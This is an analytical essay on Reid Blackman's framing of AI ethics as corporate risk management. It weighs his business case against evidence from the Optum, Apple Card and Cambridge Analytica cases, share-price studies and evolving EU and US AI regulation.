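# Reid Blackman's business case for AI ethics as risk management

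## What Blackman means by AI ethical risk

Reid Blackman is a former philosophy professor who advises companies on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He taught at Colgate University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and published in academic journals such as *Erkenntnis*, according to *Reid Blackman, PhD*, a biography from the National Association of Corporate Directors. He then founded Virtue, a consultancy, and has worked with Amazon, Merck and US Bank, among others. He has also advised the Canadian government on its AI regulations. His main works are the books *Ethical Machines* (Harvard Business Review Press, 2022) and *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge* (Virtue, April 2026).

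Blackman argues that companies should treat AI ethics as a kind of risk management. He told The Responsible Business Podcast that he had the idea for an ethics consultancy while he was a professor but saw no market for it. He changed his mind around the time of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the public learned that a political firm had gained access to the personal data of more than 50 million Facebook users. He decided that the ethical risks of new technologies were also risks to a company's reputation, and that regulators and courts would eventually catch up. He opens his October 2020 Harvard Business Review article, *A Practical Guide to Building Ethical AI*, with the same point, writing that companies that use AI to scale up their products are "also scaling their reputational, regulatory, and legal risks."

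### Four kinds of risk

Ethical risk is the chance that a company's use of a technology wrongs people, whether or not the company suffers for it. Reputational risk is the chance of losing the trust of customers, staff, investors or the public. Legal risk is the chance that someone sues the company or a court holds it liable under existing law. Regulatory risk is the chance that an authority investigates the company, penalizes it, or forces it to make a costly change under current or upcoming rules.

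In a 2026 interview with the podcast People Managing People, Blackman said it would be a nightmare for a personnel department to discover that its AI was systematically denying interviews to women over forty. Such a tool could create all four risks at once, but each can also occur alone.

Suppose the tool does screen out older women, but no applicant, journalist, lawyer or regulator ever finds out. The company has wronged the applicants and pays nothing. Now suppose the tool is fair, but a newspaper misreads the hiring figures and reports that it isn't. Good candidates stop applying, and the company has lost trust without wronging anyone. A rejected applicant might also sue, and the company might settle because a trial would cost more. Or the city might require a yearly bias audit of hiring software and fine the company for skipping it, even though the tool is fair.

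Undetected harm is a problem for a business case, an argument that a course of action serves the company's own interests, so Blackman needs such harm to be fairly rare. He thinks AI makes it rarer because of its scale. A prejudiced hiring manager turns away one person at a time, he told BRINK's *How to Implement AI Ethics in a Company Part 1*, while a discriminatory system does it to "a huge swath of people." A statistician can find a pattern across thousands of applications, and a newspaper can report it. According to the introduction to an interview with him in SAP's *Giving AI a Moral Compass*, consumers, employees and investors who find out don't care that the harm was unintentional. But automating decisions on this scale can also make discrimination harder to detect, because a woman who gets an automated rejection has less to go on than one whom a man turned down in person.

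### "AI for not bad"

Blackman separates "AI for good", using AI to benefit people, from "AI for not bad", his phrase for avoiding wrongdoing with it. In *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, he puts good above zero on a number line and bad below it, and says a company's first job is to avoid going below zero. The comparison is slightly misleading because positive and negative numbers can cancel out, and Blackman doesn't think good and bad acts do. He says that someone who helps elderly people across the street but also takes part in "bum fights" has done some good, but it still isn't OK.

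Blackman defends this priority on business as well as ethical grounds, saying that a company has to avoid harming its employees, customers and brand before it thinks about improving the world. Some critics find that a low bar. Blackman's practical worry is that if people take AI ethics to be about doing good, it becomes part of corporate social responsibility, which handles things like charitable giving and community projects. A team that does this work can pay for a coding school, but it usually has no say in whether hiring software is released. He wants the attention on how a company develops, releases and monitors its products.

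By 2023, Blackman had spent roughly five years urging people to say "AI ethical risk" instead of "AI ethics". He told Pondering AI that companies already understand risk. They have risk officers and categories of enterprise risk, and they accept that they must do some risk mitigation, so a proposal framed as risk can draw on existing people and budgets. But executives associate "ethics" with do-gooding, and they reply, "not unreasonably" in his view, that they are in business to make money and that charity is a sideline.

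Describing ethics in terms of risk can cause misunderstanding, though. Risk officers normally use "risk" to mean risk to the company, while "ethical risk" means risk to the applicant, the patient or the customer. An executive can therefore agree with the phrase while thinking only of bad publicity.

### Value statements and guardrails

Most companies that take up AI ethics begin by publishing a list of values such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Blackman calls these statements useless, and he corrected an interviewer who put it more gently. Hundreds of organizations publish nearly the same list because the words are so general that nobody could reasonably object to them. Blackman's favorite example is fairness. He says the Ku Klux Klan would happily sign a paper in favor of fairness, and the disagreement would start only when someone asked the signers what fairness is.

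Blackman thinks companies that write vague ethics statements wrongly conclude that ethics itself is vague. *Ethical Machines* begins, in O'Reilly's *AI for Good Not Bad*, with a senior executive who called AI ethics "squishy" to explain why his company was doing so little about it. Blackman replies that the company's statement was squishy. He also rejects the idea that disagreement makes ethics a matter of opinion. Jurors can disagree, each with decent reasons, about whether the butler did it, but there is still a fact about whether he did. Blackman's notion of ethical risk depends on there being ethical facts too. If there were no fact about whether a hiring tool wrongs anyone, there would be no ethical risk to manage, only the risk that people get upset.

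His 2023 remedy was to tie each value to things the company will always or never do, which he calls guardrails. "We value your privacy" gives employees no guidance, so a company might add "We will never sell customer data to a third party," which rules out a specific action and implies a check someone can carry out before any data leaves the building. Five values with five guardrails each would give a company 25 concrete things to put in place. When no guardrail settles a case, staff should have learned to spot the gray area and refer it to a committee, preferably one with an ethicist on it.

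A specific promise, such as never selling customer data, is better than a list of nouns, but it rules out only what its wording covers. A company could keep that promise and still give the data to an outside firm for free, and a ban on sales would have done little for the Facebook users in the Cambridge Analytica affair.

### From values to nightmares

Blackman uses "ethical nightmare" to mean a concrete worst outcome that an organization must prevent. He was already using the word in 2023, when he described guardrails as the way to keep nightmares from coming true. That year, in Harvard Business Review's *How to Avoid the Ethical Nightmares of Emerging Technology*, he asked leaders to define their nightmares and explain how they would prevent them. He still recommended his earlier approach, in which senior leaders learn about the technologies, agree on the risks, commission a gap analysis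 and roll out a program from the top.

AI agents changed Blackman's mind about how companies should manage ethical risk. He defines an agent as a large language model, the sort of system behind a chatbot, that has access to other tools, such as databases and email, and works out for itself how to reach a goal set by a user. In *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI*, Blackman (2025) argued that existing risk frameworks mostly suited narrow AI, or systems built for one task, such as scoring résumés. He told companies to identify their ethical risks, build internal resources and train their employees, which is essentially the same advice as the 2026 framework.

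By May 2026, Blackman had rejected the standard approach, in which executives write a company-wide policy to live up to a set of values. In Harvard Business Review's *What Are Your Company's AI Nightmares?* (2026), he called it "fundamentally broken" and "too slow, too vague, and too hard to communicate." He told People Managing People that his first book defended this approach and that he no longer stands by its fourth and seventh chapters. He still thinks the approach was reasonable for narrow AI, but that it fails for generative AI, which employees can use to produce text or images for almost any purpose, and fails worse for agents. In his 2026 book, he compares updating an old policy to cover agents to updating a guidebook on cats to cover tigers.

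The complaint about speed is the most convincing. In Blackman's experience, a board needs at least a year to pass such a policy, though the fastest he has seen took nine months. One client, a Fortune 500 maker of consumer goods, rewrote its policy to deal with generative AI. Blackman thought it was probably the most robust policy any of his clients had passed. The company was still explaining it to its departments when AI agents arrived and made it outdated.

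He also objects to the procedures attached to a policy. If a policy has twenty, he says, perhaps ten will apply to a given agent, ten will be irrelevant, and another ten that matter will be missing. This is nearly the reverse of his position in 2023, when he said values were too general to guide anyone and had to be made specific. He now objects to the specific versions because nobody can foresee which specifics an agent will call for. The objection is stronger against some guardrails than others. "Check for bias at each stage of development" only works if development has stages and the company controls them. "Never sell customer data" describes an outcome, so it applies to an agent as well as it did to a spreadsheet. Guardrails of that kind were already close to being nightmares rewritten as prohibitions.

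The Ethical Nightmare Challenge replaces the opening discussion of values with three questions. What are the organization's AI ethical nightmares? What resources will it build to avoid them? How will it train people to use those resources well? A whole company, a department or a single product team can ask them. Blackman wants small, mixed teams to do the work. For a hiring tool, the team might include someone from personnel, a data scientist, a lawyer or compliance officer and, ideally, someone from the vendor. He expects them to agree more easily than a board debating fairness, because people can recognize a disastrous hiring system without being able to define a fair one.

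The team scores each nightmare by how likely it is and how bad the impact would be, and the combined score decides what to deal with first. The ranking depends on whose harm counts as impact. For example, the team might score both out of five and multiply them. The hiring tool that quietly screens out older women might get 4 for likelihood but perhaps only 1 for damage to the company if discovery seems unlikely, for a total of 4. A chatbot that insults a customer in public might get 2 for likelihood and 4 for damage to the company, so its total of 8 puts it first. If the team instead scores the impact on the people affected, with 5 for the lost interviews and 1 for the insult, the hiring tool gets 20 and the chatbot gets 2. A team that wants to manage ethical risk has to count harm to outsiders as impact in its own right, but corporate risk management tends to focus on harm to the company.

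It is hard to judge so far how well the new method works. In *AI Ethics Programs Are Failing*, a sympathetic commentary, the business ethics speaker Gallagher (2026) repeats Blackman's report that clients are piloting it in six to ten weeks, compared with the twelve months a policy usually takes. This compares a trial with a few teams to a policy for an entire company, and it comes from Blackman, who sells the trial. The new method also departs less from the old approach than "broken" suggests. According to Gallagher, companies can keep their policies, which the small teams draw on, and their risk boards, which take the cases a team can't settle.

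Most of the business case stays the same after the change. Avoiding harm still comes before doing good, and scoring by likelihood and impact is ordinary practice for a risk officer. Blackman still ties wrongdoing to lost trust and lawsuits. In the 2026 interview he tends to list "ethical, reputational, and legal" nightmares and leave out regulatory ones, although fines do come up. He has become less accommodating about language. He set aside "ethics" partly because executives disliked it, but he won't give up "nightmare", even though an AI governance executive at a financial company asked him for something less negative.

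Blackman now also accepts, for AI agents, a version of an argument he used to reject. Consultants often claimed that ethics lets a company go faster, the way good brakes let a driver go faster. Blackman thought this was "just such BS", even if it might have helped with sales. He now prefers to talk about the steering wheel, arguing that a company that can't steer its agents will crash before it benefits from their speed.

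Blackman doesn't claim his case would persuade everyone. "I'm not persuading Zuckerberg," he told People Managing People. Facebook, now Meta, survived the Cambridge Analytica scandal and, he says, can easily pay a $100 million fine. Most companies have less money and more fragile brands, and he thinks they have obvious reasons to be careful, even setting ethics aside.

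## Whether ethical failures cost companies enough to matter

Blackman makes his business case piecemeal, across articles and interviews. The argument below is a rough reconstruction, and its numbering and wording are not his.

1. AI acts at scale, so an ethical failure wrongs many people.
2. Failures that wrong many people become known.
3. Once they are known, the company loses trust and faces investigations and lawsuits.
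4. Preventing such failures costs less than the loss the company should otherwise expect.
5. So the company has a self-interested reason to run an AI ethics program.

### Scale and discovery

Blackman says the ethical risks of AI are always large-scale. When a company runs into one, "it's never small", he told the insurer Lemonade, and he told SAP that it never harms just one person. His best example is Optum, a health services company whose algorithm picked out high-risk patients for extra care. In a 2022 Harvard Business Review article, he reported that only 18% of the patients it picked were Black, although researchers calculated that the figure should have been about 46%. The researchers estimated that health systems had applied the algorithm to at least 100 million people.

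But "never" is too strong. Blackman himself mentions law and accounting firms that gave clients work containing facts an AI had made up, and a failure like that may hurt a single client. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The claim about scale fits a system that scores everyone by the same rule better than it fits a chatbot, whose failure may depend on one conversation.

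Whether failures become known is harder to test, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. Outsiders exposed all four cases that open Blackman's 2020 article. A newspaper investigated location tracking by weather apps, academics published the Optum study in *Science*, a customer complained about his wife's Apple Card on Twitter, and a whistleblower went to the press about Cambridge Analytica. Allmendinger and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

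Exposure therefore depends on an outsider with both a motive and the right data. The researchers who found bias in Optum's algorithm could see it because they had information on how sick the patients were. Public databases have recorded more than 9,000 AI incidents since 2016, but nobody knows what share of all failures that is.

Blackman conceded to BRINK that some organizations "will get away with" ethical failures, though he called counting on that a foolish bet. Whether it is foolish depends on the odds, which he doesn't give.

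### What the four cases cost

The outcomes of Blackman's examples support his argument less than the headlines about them did. When his article came out in Harvard Business Review in October 2020, he could point to four companies in trouble, but the investigations in two of the cases had produced no public result.

Los Angeles and IBM settled their lawsuit in August 2020, two months before Blackman wrote that the city "is suing IBM". The later reprint, Blackman's *A Practical Guide to Ethical AI*, mentions the settlement. In January 2019 the City Attorney had sued IBM and its subsidiary that ran the Weather Channel app, alleging that the app asked for people's locations to give them local forecasts, then used the data for advertising and shared it with hedge funds. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Takeaways from The Weather Channel Settlement Over Location Data Practices* (2020),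 the city released all its claims in return for clearer wording on two screens and two years' notice of any changes to it. IBM separately donated about $1 million of equipment for COVID-19 contact tracing.

Another law firm, Proskauer, in *Eclipsed by Evolving Law, Policy and Technology* (2020), called the settlement "quite narrow". IBM also paid lawyers for nineteen months of litigation, including extensive discovery, but the amount is not public. The whole case probably cost IBM very little relative to its size. It also had little to do with AI, since the city could have brought the same complaint against an app that didn't use AI.

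Optum's case was arguably the gravest wrong of the four, but nobody has put a figure on what it cost the company. Its algorithm used patients' past health costs as a stand-in for their health needs. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier. Within a day of the study's publication, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They told the company to show that the algorithm wasn't biased or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their view that it appeared to "inherently prioritize white patients". Neither department seems to have announced a penalty or any other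 outcome.

Goldman Sachs had nearly the opposite experience. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Goldman, which issued the Apple Card, had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple said something similar had happened to him and his wife. The New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores from their partners, and in some couples only one partner's name was on the mortgage.

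That finding clears Goldman of breaking the law, but it doesn't settle the ethical question. Comparing people with equivalent credit histories can't show whether the histories themselves reflect an older unfairness, and the Department went on to call for changes to credit scoring. Still, Goldman was harshly criticized in public over a charge that the regulator couldn't substantiate. The regulator did fault its customer service and transparency. The customer service agent couldn't explain the decision, and cardholders had to wait six months to appeal. Goldman dropped the waiting period within days of the tweets. It might have avoided most of the trouble with a modest ethics program in which staff checked whether they could explain decisions to an angry customer, so the case partly supports Blackman's argument, though not for the reason he cited it.

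The Apple Card eventually cost Goldman Sachs and Apple money, though none of the payments were for bias. In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and $19.8 million to customers. According to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, the bank had mishandled billing disputes and misled customers about interest-free installments. Apple paid another $25 million, and the CFPB's *Apple Inc* records that the Bureau ended its order against the company in September 2025.

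Facebook paid far more than the other three. The Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty in July 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica affair prompted an investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission added $100 million because Facebook had told investors that user data might be misused when it knew that this had already happened. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action. This is good evidence that a privacy scandal can be very expensive. But the three sums total about one month of Facebook's 2019 revenue, and the original failure again involved data sharing more than AI.

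### Share prices

Fines and settlements leave out lost customers and lost trust, which matter a great deal in Blackman's case. Researchers try to capture those costs with event studies of share prices. They first estimate what a share would have returned on a given day if nothing unusual had happened, typically as α + βRₘ. Rₘ is the market's return that day, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this estimate. The sum of the abnormal returns over the days around an event is an estimate of what the event cost shareholders.

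The evidence is mixed. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures hurt more than older ones. But fairness failures did less damage than failures of accuracy, safety or privacy, which is a difficulty for Blackman, who discusses discrimination more than any other risk.

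Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report an average loss of 21%. A loss that large would support Blackman's business case, but the sample was only five firms, and one collapse can drive an average that small a group produces. *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Pennsylvania student project, examined ten large American technology companies on the day that news of a biased system came out and found no consistent effect.

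In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) studied 31 fines issued under the EU's data protection law from 2020 to 2022 for what they classed as AI ethics violations. They measured abnormal stock returns from five days before each fine to five days after. Only three of the 31 cases had a statistically significant fall, of between 9% and 13%. They conclude that for some companies "a fine is a price", and that regulation isn't deterring them.

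The study's data can't show that fines cost companies nothing, because the shares were so volatile that even large falls weren't significant. Ticketmaster's parent company fell 20% below its expected return and Twitter fell 18%, yet neither result was significant. A fine also tends to come long after the bad news. British Airways was fined in October 2020 for a data breach it had disclosed two years earlier, so investors had had plenty of time to react. The largest of the three significant falls, Amazon's, is also doubtful, because the study dates the company's €746 million fine to February 2022, but Amazon had told investors about it in July 2021.

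Studies that do find losses may also be flawed. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* covers ten years of cyberattacks and corrects for shares' tendency to move together and to become more volatile around such events. After those corrections, the market-wide loss was no longer statistically significant. Even where a loss is real, it may be small for a big company. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, analyzed 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct of all kinds and found losses of up to $89.78 million, which is less than 0.2% of the value of a $50 billion company.

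So some AI failures probably do hurt shareholders, especially in small firms, but nobody has a reliable figure for the typical loss.

### Lawsuits still in progress

Two newer disputes could turn out to be better evidence for Blackman than his original four cases. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after more than a hundred rejections, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged forty and over. Workday denies the allegations, and the 2025 ruling didn't decide whether they are true. But it showed how automation can turn one man's complaint into a case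 about a very large group, as Blackman's point about scale implies.

It is less clear who would pay. David Rice, the host of People Managing People, brought up the Workday case and asked whether employers take on liability simply by adopting tools like Workday's. Blackman later compared failures of AI agents to helicopter crashes, where the fault may lie with the designer, the manufacturer, the maintenance crew or the pilot. He thinks there is no general answer. An employer or vendor that expects the other to pay has less reason to spend money on prevention.

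The other dispute concerns OpenAI, which Florida sued in June 2026. Eight more state attorneys general followed in October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. The suits make it harder to dismiss legal risk as hypothetical, but there is no figure yet for the company's losses from them.

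US-listed companies must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. This suggests that companies have accepted Blackman's general message, or at least that their lawyers have become cautious. But in half of the 1,901 incidents, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk either before or after. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. If the filings are a fair guide, companies expect malfunctions and hacks to cost them money, but rarely expect this of harm to society at large.

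### When prevention pays

Preventing ethical failures sometimes costs little. IBM settled its case by rewriting two screens. Researchers studying Optum's algorithm cut its bias by 84% in one example by having it predict more than future cost, according to Government Technology. Blackman told Lemonade that most organizations don't need a team of ethicists and that one may be enough, or an outside ethicist called in for hard cases.

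But prevention can also create risk. Blackman gave SAP the example of a bank that wants its mortgage model to treat racial groups more fairly. To adjust the model, the bank would have to take race into account, which anti-discrimination law forbids. Adjusting it makes an investigation more likely, but without the adjustment the bank may discriminate by accident and be investigated anyway. Spending more on ethics would not remove both risks. No one seems to have published a comparison of what a company's ethics program cost and what it saved.

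Without real figures, an invented example can show what the argument depends on. Suppose a company's hiring tool wrongly screens out 2,000 women over forty every year. There is a 5% chance each year that someone exposes this, which would cost the company $10 million in legal fees, settlements and lost business. The expected loss is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000 a year. A yearly audit that finds and fixes the bias costs $200,000, so it saves the company an expected $300,000 a year and stops the tool from wrongly rejecting these women.

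Now suppose the chance of exposure is only 1%, because applicants can't compare their results. The expected loss drops to $100,000, and the audit costs twice what it saves. The tool still screens out 2,000 women a year. The audit breaks even at a 2% chance of exposure, because 2% of the $10 million loss is $200,000, the cost of the audit. Below 2%, a company that looks only at expected cost will skip the audit, however many people the tool wrongs.

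Secrecy can even cost less than the audit. If the company could cut the chance of exposure from 5% to 1% by spending $50,000 on keeping researchers away from its data, its expected cost would be $50,000 plus $100,000, which is less than the price of the audit. Concealment loses this advantage only if a cover-up makes the eventual scandal worse. If exposure would then cost $20 million, the total rises to $250,000 and the audit is cheaper again. A company might also reduce its losses by warning investors in its annual report, which costs much less than an audit but does nothing for the applicants. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

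Blackman could reply that a sensible company doesn't go by expected loss alone. People buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, because they couldn't cope with losing the house. A small firm that a $10 million loss would bankrupt could reasonably pay for the audit even at a 1% chance of exposure. This is probably the best way to understand his remark about a foolish bet, but the argument fails for companies that could easily afford the loss.

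### Meta

Blackman doesn't claim to have an argument that would persuade every company, because he accepts that ethical failures don't cost some companies enough to matter. With Meta in mind, he told People Managing People that "move fast and break things" can make sense for an amoral company whose revenue will outpace its fines and the damage to its reputation.

If anything, Blackman understates how easily Meta can absorb fines. He says it could easily pay $100 million, but the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues counted four European fines against the company in fourteen months, totaling more than €900 million, and found no significant fall in its share price around any of them. They also cite a 2021 study by Foecking, Wang and Huynh that found no significant effect from Facebook's data breaches.

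Blackman says that any company other than Meta would have been finished after Cambridge Analytica, which seems wrong. Equifax, a credit bureau whose whole business is looking after sensitive records, exposed the data of about 147 million people in 2017 and still operates. Plenty of companies can survive a scandal because they are rich or because their customers can't easily leave. These companies also tend to have the most users, so Blackman's argument is weakest for some of the companies that could do the most harm.

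### Whether ethics makes companies faster

Ethics work might also help a company adopt AI faster, in which case it would be worth the money even if the chance of getting caught were close to zero. Blackman once dismissed the claim about faster adoption as sales talk, but he now accepts it for AI agents. He expects a company that hasn't taught its staff how agents go wrong to "stumble out of the blocks".

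He also thinks that people use AI more when they understand its faults. He says he uses it for more things than most people he meets do, because he knows when to distrust it. He expects anxious employees to do the same if their managers are open about the risks. This is plausible, but an AI ethicist who uses AI every day isn't a typical employee.

Blackman says he changed his mind partly because agents have made the danger obvious, even to executives with no technical background. That explains why executives have started to listen to him, but not why ethics work would speed a company up now when it didn't before. The Apple Card suggests that haste could be costly well before agents arrived. Goldman's board heard on August 16, 2019 that the system for handling disputes was "not fully ready", according to the CFPB, and the card launched four days later. Even that case is ambiguous, because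 millions of Americans applied in the first few months, the penalties came five years later, and nobody has worked out whether a delay would have cost Goldman and Apple more than the roughly $90 million they paid.

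## Preparing for regulation before it arrives

Goldman Sachs and Apple paid penalties over the Apple Card under rules that already existed when it launched. Blackman thinks companies should also prepare for rules that don't exist yet. An ethics program takes a long time to build, so a company that waits for a law before starting will be late. In 2023 he told Pondering AI that within two to four years AI would spread through companies that thought it didn't concern them, and that by then they wouldn't even comply with the regulations that existed. He told SAP that rules "likely coming soon" from the EU and Canada were helping to persuade business leaders.

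Preparing for regulation means doing something no law yet requires, such as keeping a list of every AI system in the company, because a law probably will require it. Fixing software that rejects women job applicants for being over forty is instead overdue compliance, since the software may already break decades-old discrimination laws and people can sue over it now, as the Workday case shows. The same work can serve both purposes. Blackman told SAP that in September 2022 California's Attorney General asked the state's hospitals for an inventory of their algorithms for rating disease risk. A hospital that already kept one could answer the request by sending it.

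The argument for starting early works only if rules arrive, if they require roughly what the program already does, and if catching up late costs more than starting early. Late starts probably cost large companies more, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Blackman tells these companies to begin by comparing their current staff, policies and committees with the standard they want to meet. If they skip this, he says, the risk department finds out halfway through and halts the work. A start-up with fifty people can skip it because it has nothing to compare.

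### Europe

"We'll see regulation, for sure," Blackman said in 2023, and gave the EU's AI Act as his first example. The European Commission had published a draft of the Act in April 2021, and Compliance Week cited the draft in its coverage of *Ethical Machines* as a reason to involve compliance officers. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the following start dates for the Act's requirements.

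| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
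| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The high-risk rules matter most to the kind of company Blackman advises, because they cover AI used in hiring and credit decisions. They were supposed to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment postponing them by sixteen months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, unprepared national authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The standards will set out how providers can meet their obligations (Data Protection Report, 2026), so a company that prepared on time had to guess at some of the details.

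The delay rewarded companies that had done nothing, at the expense of the people the rules were meant to protect. When the Commission proposed it, Peter Norwood of the advocacy group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. But waiting was risky because the postponement became law only at the last moment. These companies may also have less time than they think. Richard Benjamins of OdiseIA, a Spanish institute that studies AI's effects on society, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* that two years was "just about the minimum" for preparing. By that estimate, a company starting from nothing in December 2026 would be ready a year late for the high-risk rules on hiring, even with the extension.

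The amendment also reduced what companies have to do. The original Act required them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. A company that trained everyone thoroughly in 2025 therefore did more than the law ended up requiring. The EU defends such training in terms Blackman might use, calling AI literacy "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions."

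In another respect, waiting was legally safer. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on people's ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. The amendment lets many more companies use it to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. A bank that ran this check before the amendment might have lacked a legal basis for it.

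### The United States and Canada

Blackman saw a "slim to none" chance that Congress would soon understand AI well enough to regulate it, and he thought effective federal rules might take seven to ten years. So far he has been right about Congress. *What People Are Getting Right and Wrong About AI Regulation Globally* (Peltz and Lawrence, 2026) described Congress as still debating broad frameworks in May 2026.

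His forecast left out the White House, which has acted without Congress both to oppose regulation and to impose controls. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules. The order said American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026). By May 2026 the White House had softened its opposition to regulation, according to Kahn's *The times they are a-changin'* (2026). The following month the government imposed export controls on the AI developer Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. AI executives who had paid for the deregulation campaign then asked for a formal framework, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). An ethics program built around bias and privacy would have done little to prepare a company for export controls.

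Blackman expected states and cities to fill the gap left by Congress. He thought companies would find it too complicated to follow different rules in each place and would adopt one set of standards nationwide, with roughly the same effect as a federal law. A patchwork of state rules does exist. In a forecast for 2025, Reason cited policy analyst Adam Thierer's count of hundreds of state bills and dozens of laws on AI's possible effects on elections, deepfakes and online safety.

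A common standard is harder to find in US state and local AI laws. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, not by age. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever they intended. Texas's AI law, which also took effect that month, prohibits only intentional discrimination. Blackman's nightmare of a tool that unintentionally rejects women over forty would therefore probably break the Illinois law but not the Texas one, and New York City's audit could miss it. Older discrimination laws still apply in all three places. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models deals with catastrophic risks and affects only a few developers. Colorado passed a much broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed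 it in 2025.

Blackman drew a comparison with privacy law, where some companies treat every American customer as a Californian because they can't tell who lives in California. Employers usually know where a job is, so they have less reason to apply the strictest state's hiring rules everywhere, though a vendor that sells one product nationwide might do so. Blackman also noted that there might be no strictest state to copy, because each state's law could be demanding in a different way. A company would then have to create a standard stricter than any single state's law, and he suspected that some would rather break a few rules and pay fines that were "painful but not that painful".

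The federal government has tried to remove the patchwork of state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the proposal failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). Under the December executive order, the Justice Department was then to challenge state AI laws in court. Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, calls the administration's approach a form of "hyper-regulation" because it concentrates power over AI in the executive branch. The White House has also published a framework for federal legislation. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the framework to be influential, but it creates no binding obligations. Neither the order nor the framework cancels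 a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply with state laws.

The regulation Blackman expected in Canada did not arrive. When he told Pondering AI that Canada was working on regulations and that he was advising on them, the country's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was before Parliament. The bill would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. It died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. A company that had prepared for it could reuse some of the work in Europe, but one that operated only in Canada had prepared for a law that did not pass.

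### What a delay costs

Suppose a company can bring its hiring tool up to the coming standard for $600,000 over two years, or for $900,000 in a rush. Once in place, the compliance program costs $200,000 a year to run. If the rules arrive on schedule, starting early saves $300,000.

If the rules arrive sixteen months late, the early company has spent about $267,000 running a program that no law required, and its saving shrinks to about $33,000. After eighteen months of delay, the saving is gone. If the rules never arrive, the company has spent at least $600,000 with no regulatory benefit. It may still have avoided a lawsuit or a scandal, and the applicants are better off, but those are separate reasons for having the program. A company can limit the loss by starting with cheap, reusable work, such as the inventory, and leaving expensive paperwork until the standards exist.

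### Why Blackman wants strict rules

In a New York Times op-ed published after ChatGPT's release, Blackman argued that companies won't regulate themselves well enough to protect the public. He blames competition. If two companies are working on the same product, the one that stops to check for harm may launch second. A commentary in Fortune (2023) makes the same complaint about OpenAI, which had held back an earlier model for fear of misuse but later released ChatGPT and partnered with Microsoft. The commentary infers OpenAI's motive from its conduct, though the sequence of events fits Blackman's account. A law that requires both competitors to check for harm removes the advantage of skipping the check.

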